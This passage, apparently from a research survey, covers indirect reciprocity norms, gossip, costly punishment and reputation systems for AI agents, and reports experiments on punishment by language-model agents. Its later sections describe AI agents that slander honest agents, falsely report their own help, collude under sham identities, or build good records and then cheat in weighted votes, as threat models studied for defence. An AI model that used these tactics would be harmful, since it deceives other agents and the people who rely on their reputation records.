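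In the running example b is five times c, so unconditional helpers can invade. At a 2% error rate, a discriminator gives and receives help 96% of the time, which earns it 3.84. An agent that helps everyone loses the full 1 by always helping, but it never wrongly refuses, so it receives help 98% of the time and earns 3.90. With a shared record, discriminators were slightly ahead.

The upper limit also depends on the invader. In the comparison of 16 rules, simple standing at 10% errors was stable when b was three times c, but not when b was twenty times c. The invader in that comparison rated everyone as good except when it made assessment errors, so it sometimes refused to help deserving agents too. An agent that helps without consulting any opinion avoids those refusals and is easier to program.

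Cooperation can survive invasion by unconditional helpers. In simulations by Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017, *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*), discriminators and unconditional helpers could coexist stably under private assessment. Murase and Hilbe note that untested strategies, such as helping at random, may still be able to invade such mixtures.

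### Which of the leading eight survive

In the same private model, the leading eight can be grouped by two of the verdicts on which they differ. The first is the verdict on a good donor that helps a bad recipient. L1, L3, L4 and L7 approve of the donor, which limits disagreement as it does under simple standing (L3). Cooperation under these norms stays close to its maximum when assessment errors are rare, but unconditional helpers can invade once b exceeds about twice c.

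The other four disapprove, which identifies unconditional helpers but spreads disagreement. How much cooperation survives under these four depends on how they judge a bad donor that helps a bad recipient. L2 and L5 approve, so a bad donor can regain a good reputation with every observer at once by helping, and about 80% of requests succeed when assessment errors are rare. L6 (stern judging) and L8 disapprove, so disagreements keep accumulating and at most half of all requests succeed. Defectors always invade L6, and they invade L8 unless b is more than roughly five to ten times c. L2 and L5 are stable over a wider range than L1, L3, L4 and L7, but they produce less cooperation.

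These results cover only two kinds of invader in a very large population. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues had earlier simulated small populations, in which chance matters, in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). Each agent saw 90% of the interactions between others and misread 5% of those it saw. In one experiment, a third of the 90 agents followed a norm, a third always helped and a third always defected, and none changed strategy. In another, 50 agents imitated successful members and occasionally tried a different strategy, with b = 5 and c = 1.

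| Norm | Followers' good opinions of one another | Followers' good opinions of defectors | Share of the time agents used the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| L2, consistent standing | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| L3, simple standing | 90% | 31% | Under 1% |
| L4 | 87% | 31% | Under 1% |
| L5 | 65% | 42% | Under 1% |
| L6, stern judging | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| L7, staying | 86% | 5% | 24% |
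| L8, judging | 0% | 0% | 50%, without cooperation |

L3 to L6, which reward defectors for refusing to cooperate with one another, cannot spread again once defectors have taken over. L8 survives only because its followers consider everyone bad and behave exactly like defectors. L2 survives best, but even then the population rarely cooperates more than about 65% of the time.

This is consistent with the finding that simple standing can be stable in a large population, because Hilbe and colleagues also required a norm to return after a collapse, and they used a ratio of b to c outside the range in which simple standing resists invasion by unconditional helpers.

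Hilbe and colleagues also examined how a population recovers from one disagreement. They started with a population in which one agent considered one other bad and all other opinions were good, and they allowed no further errors. Under L1, L2, L3 and L5, the population always returned to full agreement. Under L4, L6, L7 and L8, it could split permanently into two camps, each considering its own members good and the other's bad. Recovery was least likely and slowest under L6 and L8, where a single disagreement caused one further refusal on average. Recovery under L2 could take long enough that new errors would normally occur first, which helps explain L2's modest cooperation rate.

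*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* replaces the good and bad labels with a continuous scale. It, too, traces the differences in recovery speed to how observers judge a good donor that helps a bad recipient.

### Exchanging opinions

If disagreement is the problem, agents can compare notes. Mari Kawakatsu and colleagues modeled this in 2024, and Murase and Hilbe reanalyzed their model. Agents first form opinions independently. They then gossip, and in each exchange one agent adopts another's opinion of a third. A number τ, the gossip duration, measures how much of this takes place before the next round of observations. Its effect on agreement is

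1 − h_G = (1 − h)e^(−τ).

With no gossip, observers' opinions are independent. As τ grows, their opinions approach a shared record. The table shows this formula's results for stern judging in a population of 50, with 2% assessment errors.

| Gossip duration τ | Times each opinion is replaced per round | Good opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.11 | 3 | 56% |
| 1 | 25 | 94% |
| 3 | 75 | 98% |

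When b is five times c, the second row is also the point where stern judging becomes stable. A little gossip makes cheating unprofitable, but cooperation needs much more gossip. Simple standing, by contrast, starts at 87.5% good opinions without any gossip, but unconditional helpers keep their advantage over those who refuse bad recipients until τ exceeds about 1.5.

The number of gossip exchanges needed for a given τ rises with the cube of the population size. At the stability threshold for stern judging, 50 agents need about 7,000 exchanges per round and 1,000 agents need about 56 million. Speakers, listeners and subjects are chosen at random in the model, so a better-organised system could need fewer exchanges. Copying opinions makes them more alike without making them more accurate, and nobody in the model lies.

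### Trusting one judge

Agents can also reach agreement by having one trusted judge publish a label for each agent, as Arunas Radzvilavicius, Taylor Kessinger and Joshua Plotkin proposed in 2021. If everyone follows the judge, agents don't need to compare opinions with one another, and the results for shared records apply again. If 2% of assessments are wrong and there are no other errors, about 98% of labels are good under stern judging, and the rule is stable whenever b exceeds about 1.04 times c.

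In return, agents must follow the judge's verdict even when they know it is wrong. Suppose C saw A cheat, but the judge missed it and still calls A good. If C refuses to help A, the judge will mark C bad, and C will lose a reputation worth 5 to save 1, so C does better by helping A. A donor's reputation depends on whether it agrees with those who judge it, even when they are wrong about the recipient. The judge's mistakes also reach everyone at once. If agents stop trusting the judge, they go back to private opinions and start disagreeing again.

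### Judging from the donor's point of view

Observers can also keep their different opinions of the recipient and ask whether the donor acted correctly given what the donor believed. Radzvilavicius, Plotkin and Alexander Stewart studied this form of empathy in 2019. In the running example, E considers A good but knows that C considers A bad. E judges C's refusal from C's point of view and accepts it as justified, so their disagreement about A does not lead to one about C.

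The independent approximation shows how much this can help. Let e be the chance that an observer uses the donor's opinion of the recipient instead of its own. A discriminator always acts correctly by its own opinion, so under stern judging

h = μ + (1 − 2μ)[e + (1 − e)(h² + (1 − h)²)].

At 2% errors, h rises from 50% when e is 0 to 87.5% when e is 0.5 and 98% when e is 1. Discriminating also becomes worthwhile again. When e is 0.5, b = 5 and c = 1, a discriminator earns 3.5, compared with 3.3 for an agent that helps everyone and 0.7 for one that helps no one. This assumes that agents with unconditional strategies also hold opinions that observers can look up.

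The drawbacks come from that last assumption. Observers must know what the donor believed, and a donor that refused out of stinginess would want them to think it had a reason. Honest mistakes also go unpunished. If C wrongly considers B bad and refuses to help it, B loses 5 but observers still approve of C, so C has no incentive to check its opinion more carefully.

### Combining several observations

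An observer can also look at more than one action before judging a donor, an approach that Sebastián Michel-Mata and colleagues examined in 2024. Suppose each observer looks at two of a donor's actions and marks the donor bad only if both seem wrong. If a single action seems right with probability g, the observer marks the donor good with probability h = 1 − (1 − g)². Under stern judging with independent opinions and an error rate of μ, g = μ + (1 − 2μ)(h² + (1 − h)²). When μ is 2%, more than 99.9% of opinions are good, compared with half when observers look at only one action. An agent that helps no one is seen as good only 4% of the time.

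Tolerance matters more here than the extra information. If observers looked at two actions and required both to seem right, the share of good opinions would fall to about 32%, lower than if they looked at only one.

But agents can exploit that tolerance. With b = 5 and c = 1, an agent that refuses about 9% of requests at random would earn 4.03, while a discriminator would earn 4.00, because observers seldom see two of the agent's refusals together. Someone must also collect the additional observations, and a second observation doesn't help if the observer makes the same mistake about both actions.

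### Graded scores

Graded scores extend the same idea by letting observations accumulate. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid and colleagues gave each agent a private score for every other agent, from −5 to +5. An observer adds a point when its norm would assign a good label and subtracts one when it would assign a bad label. It treats an agent as good or bad depending on whether that agent's score clears a threshold of zero. A single misreading usually moves a well-regarded agent from +5 to +4, which doesn't change anyone's behavior and so doesn't cause a second disagreement.

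They repeated the earlier simulations of small populations, again with 5% perception errors and b set to five times c. Agents now used L1, L2 and L7 more than 80% of the time each, compared with 30% or less for L1 and L7 under binary labels. Cooperation under these three norms stayed around 85% even when the error rate rose to 10%. L8 also improved considerably. Followers of L3 to L6 now thought well of one another but still lost to defectors. Finer scores correct occasional mistakes, but they do not help when a norm keeps raising defectors' scores for refusing to cooperate with other defectors.

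However, observers detect defectors more slowly when there are more reputation levels. An agent with a score of +5 can wrong at least five good recipients before an observer turns against it. Schmid and colleagues accordingly found that an intermediate number of levels worked best. Similarly, in the continuous model, b must be larger relative to c for cooperation to be stable when reputations respond less to each observed action.

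Scores also differ from simple forgiveness, which rescued image scoring in the form of generous scoring. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* tested two kinds of forgiveness with the leading eight. When observers sometimes replaced a bad verdict with a good one, cooperation declined under every norm that had sustained it, even in simulations without errors. Each observer forgave at random, so one would excuse a refusal that another condemned, which created new disagreements. When donors instead sometimes helped recipients they considered bad, everyone could see the same act of help. This did less harm, but only L7 benefited, most when donors helped about 8% of the agents they would otherwise have refused.

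## Punishment that costs the punisher

Under every norm so far, C punishes A by withholding help. Costly punishment gives C a third option. C can give up α of its own payoff to reduce A's payoff by β, again with α = 1 and β = 3.

### When punishing a bad agent pays

*Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* compares two ways of treating bad recipients. Under a refusing norm, donors are discriminators and a good reputation is worth b more than a bad one, as before. Under a punishing norm, donors help good recipients and punish bad ones. A bad agent then misses out on b and also loses β, so a good reputation is worth b + β more than a bad one, or 8 instead of 5.

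Let q be 1 − 2μ, where μ is the rate of assessment errors. It is 1 when labels are always right and 0 when they are random. Let ξ be the share of refusals that observers recognise as refusals. If observers condemn any donor that does not punish a bad recipient, the punishing norm is stable under two conditions:

- Helping a good recipient pays if qξ(b + β) > c.
- Punishing a bad recipient pays if q(b + β) > α.

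The first condition includes ξ because a donor that refuses a good recipient escapes blame whenever the refusal is mistaken for help. The second omits ξ because, under this norm, a donor is blamed whether it helps or refuses a bad recipient, so it gains nothing when a refusal is misread. With 2% of labels wrong and every refusal recognised, both left-hand sides are 7.68 and both costs are 1.

Without such a norm, C would rather let someone else punish A. C loses 1 by punishing A, nobody receives the 3 that A loses, and any improvement in A's behavior mostly benefits A's later partners. Kim and Murase call this the second-order free-riding problem. The punishing norm solves it by giving C a bad label unless C punishes A, so that C's next donor punishes C. But this also removes the protection that earlier norms gave to justified refusal, because C now looks as bad for merely refusing A as A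 did for refusing B.

Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, state that a norm must condemn any deviation that costs less than the action it prescribes. This also applies to norms that tell donors to refuse help to bad recipients rather than punish them. If punishing costs less than helping, observers must condemn donors who punish good recipients. Otherwise a donor could punish a good recipient instead of helping it, save money and keep its good label.

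These conditions apply to a population that already follows the norm. Where nobody helps or punishes, the first agent to punish loses 1 and gains nothing. How a punishing norm could start is still an open question.

### Which errors make punishment worthwhile

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested all 64 second-order assessment rules for three actions, each with nine action rules, to find which stable combination gives the highest average payoff. They found that refusing gives a higher payoff than punishing whenever refusing is stable. The best norms of each type leave the same share of agents with good labels, but every punishment lowers the pair's combined payoff by α + β. With 2% wrong labels in the running example, agents earn an average of 3.84 from one turn as donor and one as recipient in a punishing population, and 3.92 in a refusing population.

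Punishing can therefore be the best option only when refusing no longer sustains help. In their model, this happens when labels are so unreliable that many innocent agents look bad and are punished. In their numerical example, where b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 2, punishing is the most efficient choice only if between 25% and 28.6% of labels are wrong. With fewer errors, refusing is better, and with more, the population would be better off if nobody ever helped or punished. If β is 2.5 or more, the range disappears. A harsher punishment deters cheating even when labels are unreliable, but it makes each wrong label more damaging.

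They also simulated two groups, one with a refusing norm and one with a punishing norm, whose members could move to the other group if it earned more. The more efficient norm quickly took over.

Their model assumes that observers always see the action correctly. The 2024 work on low detectability instead lets observers mistake refusals for help. Agents who follow a punishing norm never intend to refuse, so there are no refusals to misread and their labels stay accurate. A cheat still often goes undetected, but the threat of losing an extra β makes up for this.

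Two populations both have b = 1.5, c = 1, α = 1 and β = 3. In the first, 22% of labels are wrong and observers miss 10% of refusals. In the second, 5% of labels are wrong and observers miss 44%. The product qξ is one half in both, so cheating is equally risky, and punishing sustains help but refusing does not. But the first population earns −0.50 per pair of turns, less than if nobody helped, while the second earns 0.28 out of a possible 0.50.

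Kim and Murase find a similar result when the recipient's label is often unknown. Donors still help unknown recipients and punish only those they know to be bad, a rule they compare to the presumption of innocence. If everyone can look up the label with probability q_f, cooperation is stable when q_f(b + β) exceeds both c and α. In the running example, punishing can sustain cooperation with up to 87.5% of labels unknown, while refusing to help can sustain it with up to 80% unknown. Almost nobody has a bad label, so donors rarely punish and the population earns nearly the maximum payoff.

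The next table applies these models to the running example, one kind of error at a time. The last column gives a punishing population's payoff at the point where refusing stops working. A population in which nobody helps or punishes earns 0.

| What goes wrong | Refusing sustains help until | Payoff from punishing at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Observers record the wrong label | 40% of labels are wrong | 0.80 |
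| Observers mistake refusals for help | 80% of refusals pass for help | 4.00 |
| The recipient's label is unknown | 80% of labels are unknown | 4.00 |
| Intended help fails | 80% of attempts fail | −1.33 |

Kim and Murase conclude that punishment is useful when errors let cheats escape and harmful when errors lower cooperation. An agent that follows the norm can get a bad label by mistake or because its attempt to help failed, and other agents then give up some of their own payoff to harm it. Ohtsuki and colleagues found little use for punishment because they studied wrong labels. The two later studies considered gaps in information that mainly protect cheats.

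False accusations may be hard to rule out among AI agents. If observers keep misreading the way B reports its work, a punishing norm makes B lose 8 each time it is the recipient, while a refusing norm makes it lose 5. A punishing norm is therefore safest where observers rarely accuse anyone wrongly, even if they miss many defections.

### Telling a punisher from a free rider

Observers can recognise costly punishment more easily than refusal, because a free rider would not give up payoff to punish. In one variant of the punishing norm, observers approve of both punishing a bad recipient and refusing to help, and condemn only helping. C could then refuse to help A without giving up any payoff. But if observers mistake the refusal for help, C gets a bad label, while in this model nobody mistakes punishment for help. In a population that already punishes and where 2% of labels are wrong, C does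 better to punish once observers mistake more than about 13% of refusals for help.

The 2024 work suggests that costly punishment may be especially useful when opinions are private, because it could separate free riders from agents with a good reason to refuse. This conjecture covers only part of the problem. If E considers A good and sees C punish A, E sees an attack on a good agent, however much C gave up to punish A. If E then punishes C, both lose resources because of their disagreement, whereas E would have lost nothing by refusing.

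A can also punish C in revenge. Observers with a shared record can recognise this, because C had a good label when A punished it. Under the punishing norm in the running example, A loses 1 from its payoff and also loses its chance of a good reputation worth 8, so revenge is a bad choice. This protection fails if observers cannot tell who punished whom, or if A and its observers believe that C was the wrongdoer.

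People sometimes punish those who cooperate, which researchers call antisocial punishment. The evidence comes from public goods games, in which each player decides how much to pay into a pool that benefits the whole group. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, recounts a 2008 study by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, which found that the extent of this behavior varies between societies. One explanation is that punished free riders take revenge on the cooperators they hold responsible. Even so, in the human data that Teo uses for comparison, the option to punish raised contributions in the final round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens out of 20.

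*Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) notes that punishment makes groups less efficient in the short term, and that they need many interactions to make up the loss before they benefit.

Reputation seems to help people direct punishment at those who behave selfishly. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, people punish much less when they can also build reputations, and the punishment that remains falls mainly on free riders. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (2024) reports on games in four rural Colombian communities, where people were generally more likely to pay to punish someone with a reputation for selfishness. The effect was clear in three communities and uncertain in the fourth.

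### Language-model agents that can punish

In the theory, C punishes A because observers reward C for it. Four experiments let language-model agents punish without any such assessment rule, so they show whom the models punish when they have no norm to follow. Newer models have since replaced those used in all four experiments.

*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would pay to punish unfairness between strangers. In each of 60 trials, one player proposed how to split $30 with another. The agent, as a third party, could accept the split and keep its own $10, or spend part of that money to wipe out the proposer's earnings. Each agent's prompt gave it a demographic profile and a personality. For comparison, 54 people completed the same task.

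DeepSeek-v3 punished most often, punishing unequal splits at a high rate largely regardless of the price. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o came closest to the human participants, who punished less as splits became fairer or punishment became more expensive. However, the GPT models punished very unfair splits more often than people did. LLaMA-3-8B punished frequently but distinguished less between cases, and Qwen-2.5-7B rarely punished at all. Some models will therefore pay to punish an unfair stranger with no prospect of a return. The experiment left out reputations and retaliation, and the unfair player was always easy to identify.

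*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an earlier experiment, now mainly of historical interest, that added punishment to a version of the donation game. Twelve agents played 12 rounds in each of 10 generations, and recipients received twice what donors gave up. After each generation the richer half survived, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Donors saw what the recipient had last given and to whom, and a chain of earlier donations going back at most three rounds. In the punishment condition, a donor could also spend x units to remove 2x from the recipient. Vallinder and Hughes did five runs with each model.

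| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect of the option on final resources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Large decrease |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Increase |

Gemini's result fits the theory that frequent punishment does harm, since each punishment destroys resources on both sides. Claude's result is harder to interpret because its agents punished only about four times in the roughly 7,200 encounters the design implies. The threat alone may have encouraged them to give more, but chance is also a plausible explanation. Without punishment, Claude's results varied greatly between runs. Cooperation grew in the three runs where first-generation donations averaged at least 50% of a donor's resources and failed in the two where they averaged 44% and 47%. With five runs per condition, a few starting strategies that happened to be more generous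 could have produced the increase.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, they chose a group with sanctions or one without, then contributed up to 20 tokens to their group's pool. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6 and was split equally among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, members could spend a token to give another member 1 token or take away 3. This creates the same temptation as in the theory, because each agent gains if others pay to enforce contributions.

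The human figures in the table come from an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, which was the basis for the design. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | Near zero by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
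| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the reverse. Llama matched the human level of contributions almost entirely through rewards. Relying on rewards may be sensible, because a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys 4 tokens in total. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether models that rely on rewards understand deterrence at all.

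The ratio cannot settle that question. Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and both GPT-4o models produced no free riders, so they had few obvious targets. The o1 models produced many, but those agents mostly chose the group without sanctions, where nobody could punish them. A better test would be to place a persistent free rider in a group of Llama agents and see whether they punish it. The figures for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini also come from one run each, compared with five for the other models.

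Teo looked more closely at who gets punished. Groups of four Qwen 2.5 agents, all running the same model, played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and each token put into the shared pool paid 0.4 tokens to every member. In the punishment condition, agents saw what the others had contributed and could then anonymously assign up to 10 punishment points to each. A point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Teo tested six sizes of the model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

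The targeting slope in the table shows how the punishment a target received changes with the target's contribution. A positive slope means higher contributors received more punishment.

| Model size, billions of parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
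| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The option to punish lowered final contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whereas it raised people's by about 12. People had more room to improve, because without punishment their contributions had fallen to 3.0 by the final round, while the models' had not collapsed. But all the models were well short of 20 tokens, so they had room to improve too, and this difference doesn't explain why punishment lowered their contributions.

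At three of the six model sizes, high contributors drew more punishment. That could discourage contributions, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since contributions fell most with the 3-billion model, and punishment there barely depended on how much an agent contributed. Revenge doesn't seem to explain why high contributors were punished. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next stayed between −0.13 and 0.12. At 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the pattern also appeared in the first round, before anyone had a reason to retaliate. The 7-billion model, by contrast, punished low contributors at first and high contributors later.

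Teo also replaced the word "punishment" with "deduction", "fee" or "points" while keeping the payoffs the same. No wording consistently raised or lowered contributions across model sizes, so the word "punishment" does not explain the decline.

Teo treats the targeting result as preliminary because the slope changed direction between model sizes and shifted considerably with the wording of the sanction. When the software could not read an agent's answer, it recorded zero punishment, so the models may have punished more than it recorded. The fall in contributions is the firmer result, though it comes from a single model family. The largest model did punish low contributors more, and testing current models could show whether that continues as capability increases.

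Anonymity also removed the safeguard that the theory relies on. An agent that attacked the highest contributor lost only the points it spent on the attack, because nobody could identify it. Under a punishing norm with a shared record, observers would have given that agent a bad label, and its next donor would have had a reason to punish it.

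## False reports and manipulated records

The errors discussed so far were honest, such as a misread action or a failed attempt to help. An agent that lies can choose whom to harm and when, so a few false reports can do more damage than the same number of random mistakes.

### What agents can falsify

In the examples below, X is an honest agent and A is still the cheat.

| Manipulation | What is false | Example |
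|---|---|---|
| False self-report | The donor's account of its own act | A refuses B and reports that it helped |
| Slander | An account of what an honest agent did | X helps A, and A reports that X refused |
| Mutual praise | The accounts that colluding agents give of one another | A and E each report help that never took place |
| Discarded identity | The claim to be a newcomer | A refuses B, then registers again under a new name |

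*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists the last three among the standard attacks on reputation systems, under the names bad-mouthing, collusion and whitewashing. It also lists the Sybil attack, in which one actor controls many identities and so needs no accomplices. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses three extra identities to report good dealings with its main one.

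A record can also mislead when every entry is true. An agent may help until it has a good reputation and then start to cheat. An AI agent's owner can even replace the program behind its identity overnight. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and do not directly address this.

### One slander under three rules

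Suppose X checks a calculation for A, but A falsely reports that X refused. The shared record now marks X as bad. X then asks C for help, and C refuses. X asks D, and D helps. The table shows how observers judge C and D if they believe A's report and if they know that X had helped A.

| Assessment rule | C, if observers believe A | D, if observers believe A | C, if observers know the truth | D, if observers know the truth |
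|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Bad | Good | Bad | Good |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

If everyone accepts the record, the only relevant columns are the two in which observers believe A. Under image scoring, C loses its good reputation because it acted on the slander, and the next discriminator that refuses C loses its own. Under simple standing, only X suffers. Under stern judging, D loses its good reputation because it helped an honest agent. As with a trusted judge's mistakes, D does better to follow the record and refuse X, even if it knows that A lied.

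If some observers know the truth, C loses its good reputation with them under every rule, even though it only acted on what the record showed. As with honest disagreements, stern judging is the only rule under which observers also disagree about D.

Simple standing and stern judging protect C because they take X's label into account, but A can exploit this. If A simply refuses X, it saves 1 but loses a reputation worth 5. If A first gets X marked bad, the refusal looks justified, so A saves the 1 and keeps its reputation. X loses A's help, worth 5, and another 5 on average because of the bad label. Getting X marked bad would not protect A's reputation under image scoring, where refusing anyone counts against A.

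Suppose A slandered every recipient before refusing to help, and others always believed A. A would earn 5 from one turn as donor and one as recipient, while an honest discriminator earns 4. Simple standing and stern judging pass the two-part stability test, but that test covers only deviations in whom to help, not in what to report. The rest of the leading eight have the same weakness because they also excuse justified refusals. A defence therefore has to either make slander ineffective or impose a loss on the slanderer.

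### Checking reports and reporters

An agent can compare what it hears with what it has experienced. Nakamaru and Kawata (2004), in *Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors*, simulated players who met at random for single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of their 39 strategies combined rules for playing, starting rumours and passing them on. "Advisors" cooperated and warned others about defectors, while "liars" defected and falsely told others that they themselves were cooperative.

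Advisors kept liars out even when the same two players seldom met twice. But when true rumours were scarce and false ones spread quickly, both advisors and cooperative players who relied on their own past experience failed to keep liars out. Players who passed on only the rumours they heard from those who had cooperated with them still succeeded under these conditions. Past experience was therefore more useful for judging the player who reported a rumour than the player it was about, probably because a player meets few of the others, but each of those few can report on many.

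This defence assumes that agents who help also tell the truth. That was true in the simulation, where the liars always defected. A more careful slanderer could help C to gain its trust, then lie about X.

Odouard and Price make false reports punishable. They start with agents that follow stern judging and label their partners after each encounter. An agent's labels don't affect its own payoff, so an agent that labels everyone good earns as much as an honest one, and false reporting can spread by drift. In their second model, an observer checks each agent's report with probability p and marks the agent bad if the observer would have given a different label. Honest reporting is then stable, provided that agents occasionally make mistakes. Without mistakes, no agent would ever refuse to cooperate, so nobody would find out how a reporter labels a refusal.

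Silence counts as a lie in this model, which matters because silence can also distort a record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions that eBay users apparently hesitated to leave negative feedback because they feared getting it in return.

In Odouard and Price's model, lying brings no direct gain, so any chance of a check deters it. A's slander is harder to deter because it lets A avoid helping. If b = 5, c = 1, actions and labels each have a 2% error rate, and agents care about the future as much as the present, the model's formula implies that with a 10% chance of a check, a false report loses the reporter about 0.46 on average. The chance would have to be about 23% to outweigh the 1 that A saves by not helping. The observers must also know what really happened and not be working with A.

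### Signed evidence and payment records

A digital signature shows who issued a message. If A signs a receipt when X helps it, X can use the receipt to disprove a later claim by A that X refused. But an agent that plans to slander X has a strong reason not to sign, and a signed statement can still be false.

In *AGNT2* (2026), a design for markets where AI agents buy services from one another, colluding agents can sign any number of sham dealings among themselves, but they cannot forge an outsider's signature. The design therefore gives more weight to the number of different partners an agent has had than to the number of dealings. It also requires a deposit for each identity, which should be worth more than the reputation a sham dealing can earn. This limits mutual praise as long as the colluders cannot afford many identities.

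Payments are harder to fake than praise because they cost money. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derived ratings from 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million in total, over 157 days. A buyer's rating of a provider depends on chains of payments that link the provider to others the buyer already trusts, so fake buyers who pay only one another gain little influence. In simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20% of those buyers' total spending. Manipulation was about 23 times harder than under collaborative filtering, the standard method of recommending what similar buyers chose.

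A fifth of total spending may still be affordable, since the average payment in the data was about 9 cents. A payment shows that A and X traded, but a missing payment doesn't show that X refused, because A may never have asked or may have found a better offer. Ratings of this kind can therefore protect X from invented complaints, but they cannot establish whether C was justified in refusing A.

### The price of a new identity

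Friedman and Resnick studied a large population in which some players leave after each round and newcomers replace them. Players meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, and everyone can look up what each identity has done. If identities are fixed, full cooperation is possible under a rule much like those above, in which players cooperate with newcomers and anyone who followed the rule in the previous round, and refuse to cooperate with anyone who broke it.

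Free identities undermine this rule, because a player can cheat, register again and be trusted as a newcomer. Full cooperation is still an equilibrium if everyone stops cooperating forever after a single defection, but then one mistake or one malicious player ends cooperation for everyone. A more robust convention is to distrust newcomers until they have "paid their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. Friedman and Resnick prove that when players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium in a large population does substantially better than this.

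In the running example, newcomers would start with a bad label and, on average, miss one check, worth 5, before their first turn as donor. An agent that stays for 20 turns in each role can earn about 80, so it loses roughly 6%, but a short-lived agent may leave before anyone helps it.

An entry fee lets agents trust newcomers at once. With c = 1, A saves 1 by refusing B. It then needs a new identity only if it asks for help before its next turn as donor, which happens half the time. A therefore pays half the fee on average, so the fee deters it only if the fee is more than 2. The fee also limits the damage from slander, because X can buy a new identity too. But Friedman and Resnick point out that it keeps out players who expect to earn little.

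Friedman and Resnick prefer a certificate that gives each person one permanent identity in each community without revealing who the person is. This requires an issuer that can tell people apart. For AI agents, the issuer would have to identify owners, since one owner can run thousands of copies of an agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) goes further by proposing to tie each agent's identity to its owner's verified legal identity before the agent may enter a market. Owners could no longer escape a bad record by starting a new agent, but they would lose the anonymity that Friedman and Resnick wanted to keep.

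Even a permanent identity reveals little about what an agent will do next. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in trade between AI agents, notes that signatures and wallet addresses carry no information about an agent's capabilities or operating policies.

### Agents that turn on a good reputation

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence against agents that build a good reputation and then exploit it. In the experiments, ten agents answer the same question and a weighted vote decides the result. If weights depend only on past performance, three malicious agents with excellent records can outvote seven honest ones. MiniRep therefore also examines each current answer, lowers the weight of any that look wrong or manipulative, and limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model.

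For each kind of task, Zhang and colleagues compared MiniRep with seven other methods under 112 combinations of attack type, attackers and models. On competition mathematics, MiniRep answered 62% of questions correctly on average, against 54% for the best alternative. On programming, the two were almost level, at 78.2% and 77.9%. MiniRep did slightly worse on one of two measures of emotion recognition. In eight programming tests where the attackers had first built up good records, MiniRep won five and tied two.

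These gains depend on judging an answer on its merits, which is easier when ten agents have answered the same question. An observer could similarly check C's help by looking at the calculation. But a refusal leaves no work to examine, so the observer must still rely on A's record to assess it.

### Gossip among language-model agents

Most of these defences add something that agents cannot produce by talking, such as payments or verified identities. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language-model agents do with talk alone, using a system called ALIGN. Nine agents play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Each pair meets only once over the 36 rounds, so nobody can repay a favor, and every agent is the donor four times.

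Only the recipient sees what the donor did. The recipient then posts a public message in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and everyone can read all earlier messages. The instructions tell agents to maximise their own long-term payoff and say that the game continues indefinitely. They do not tell agents to cooperate or how to judge a refusal.

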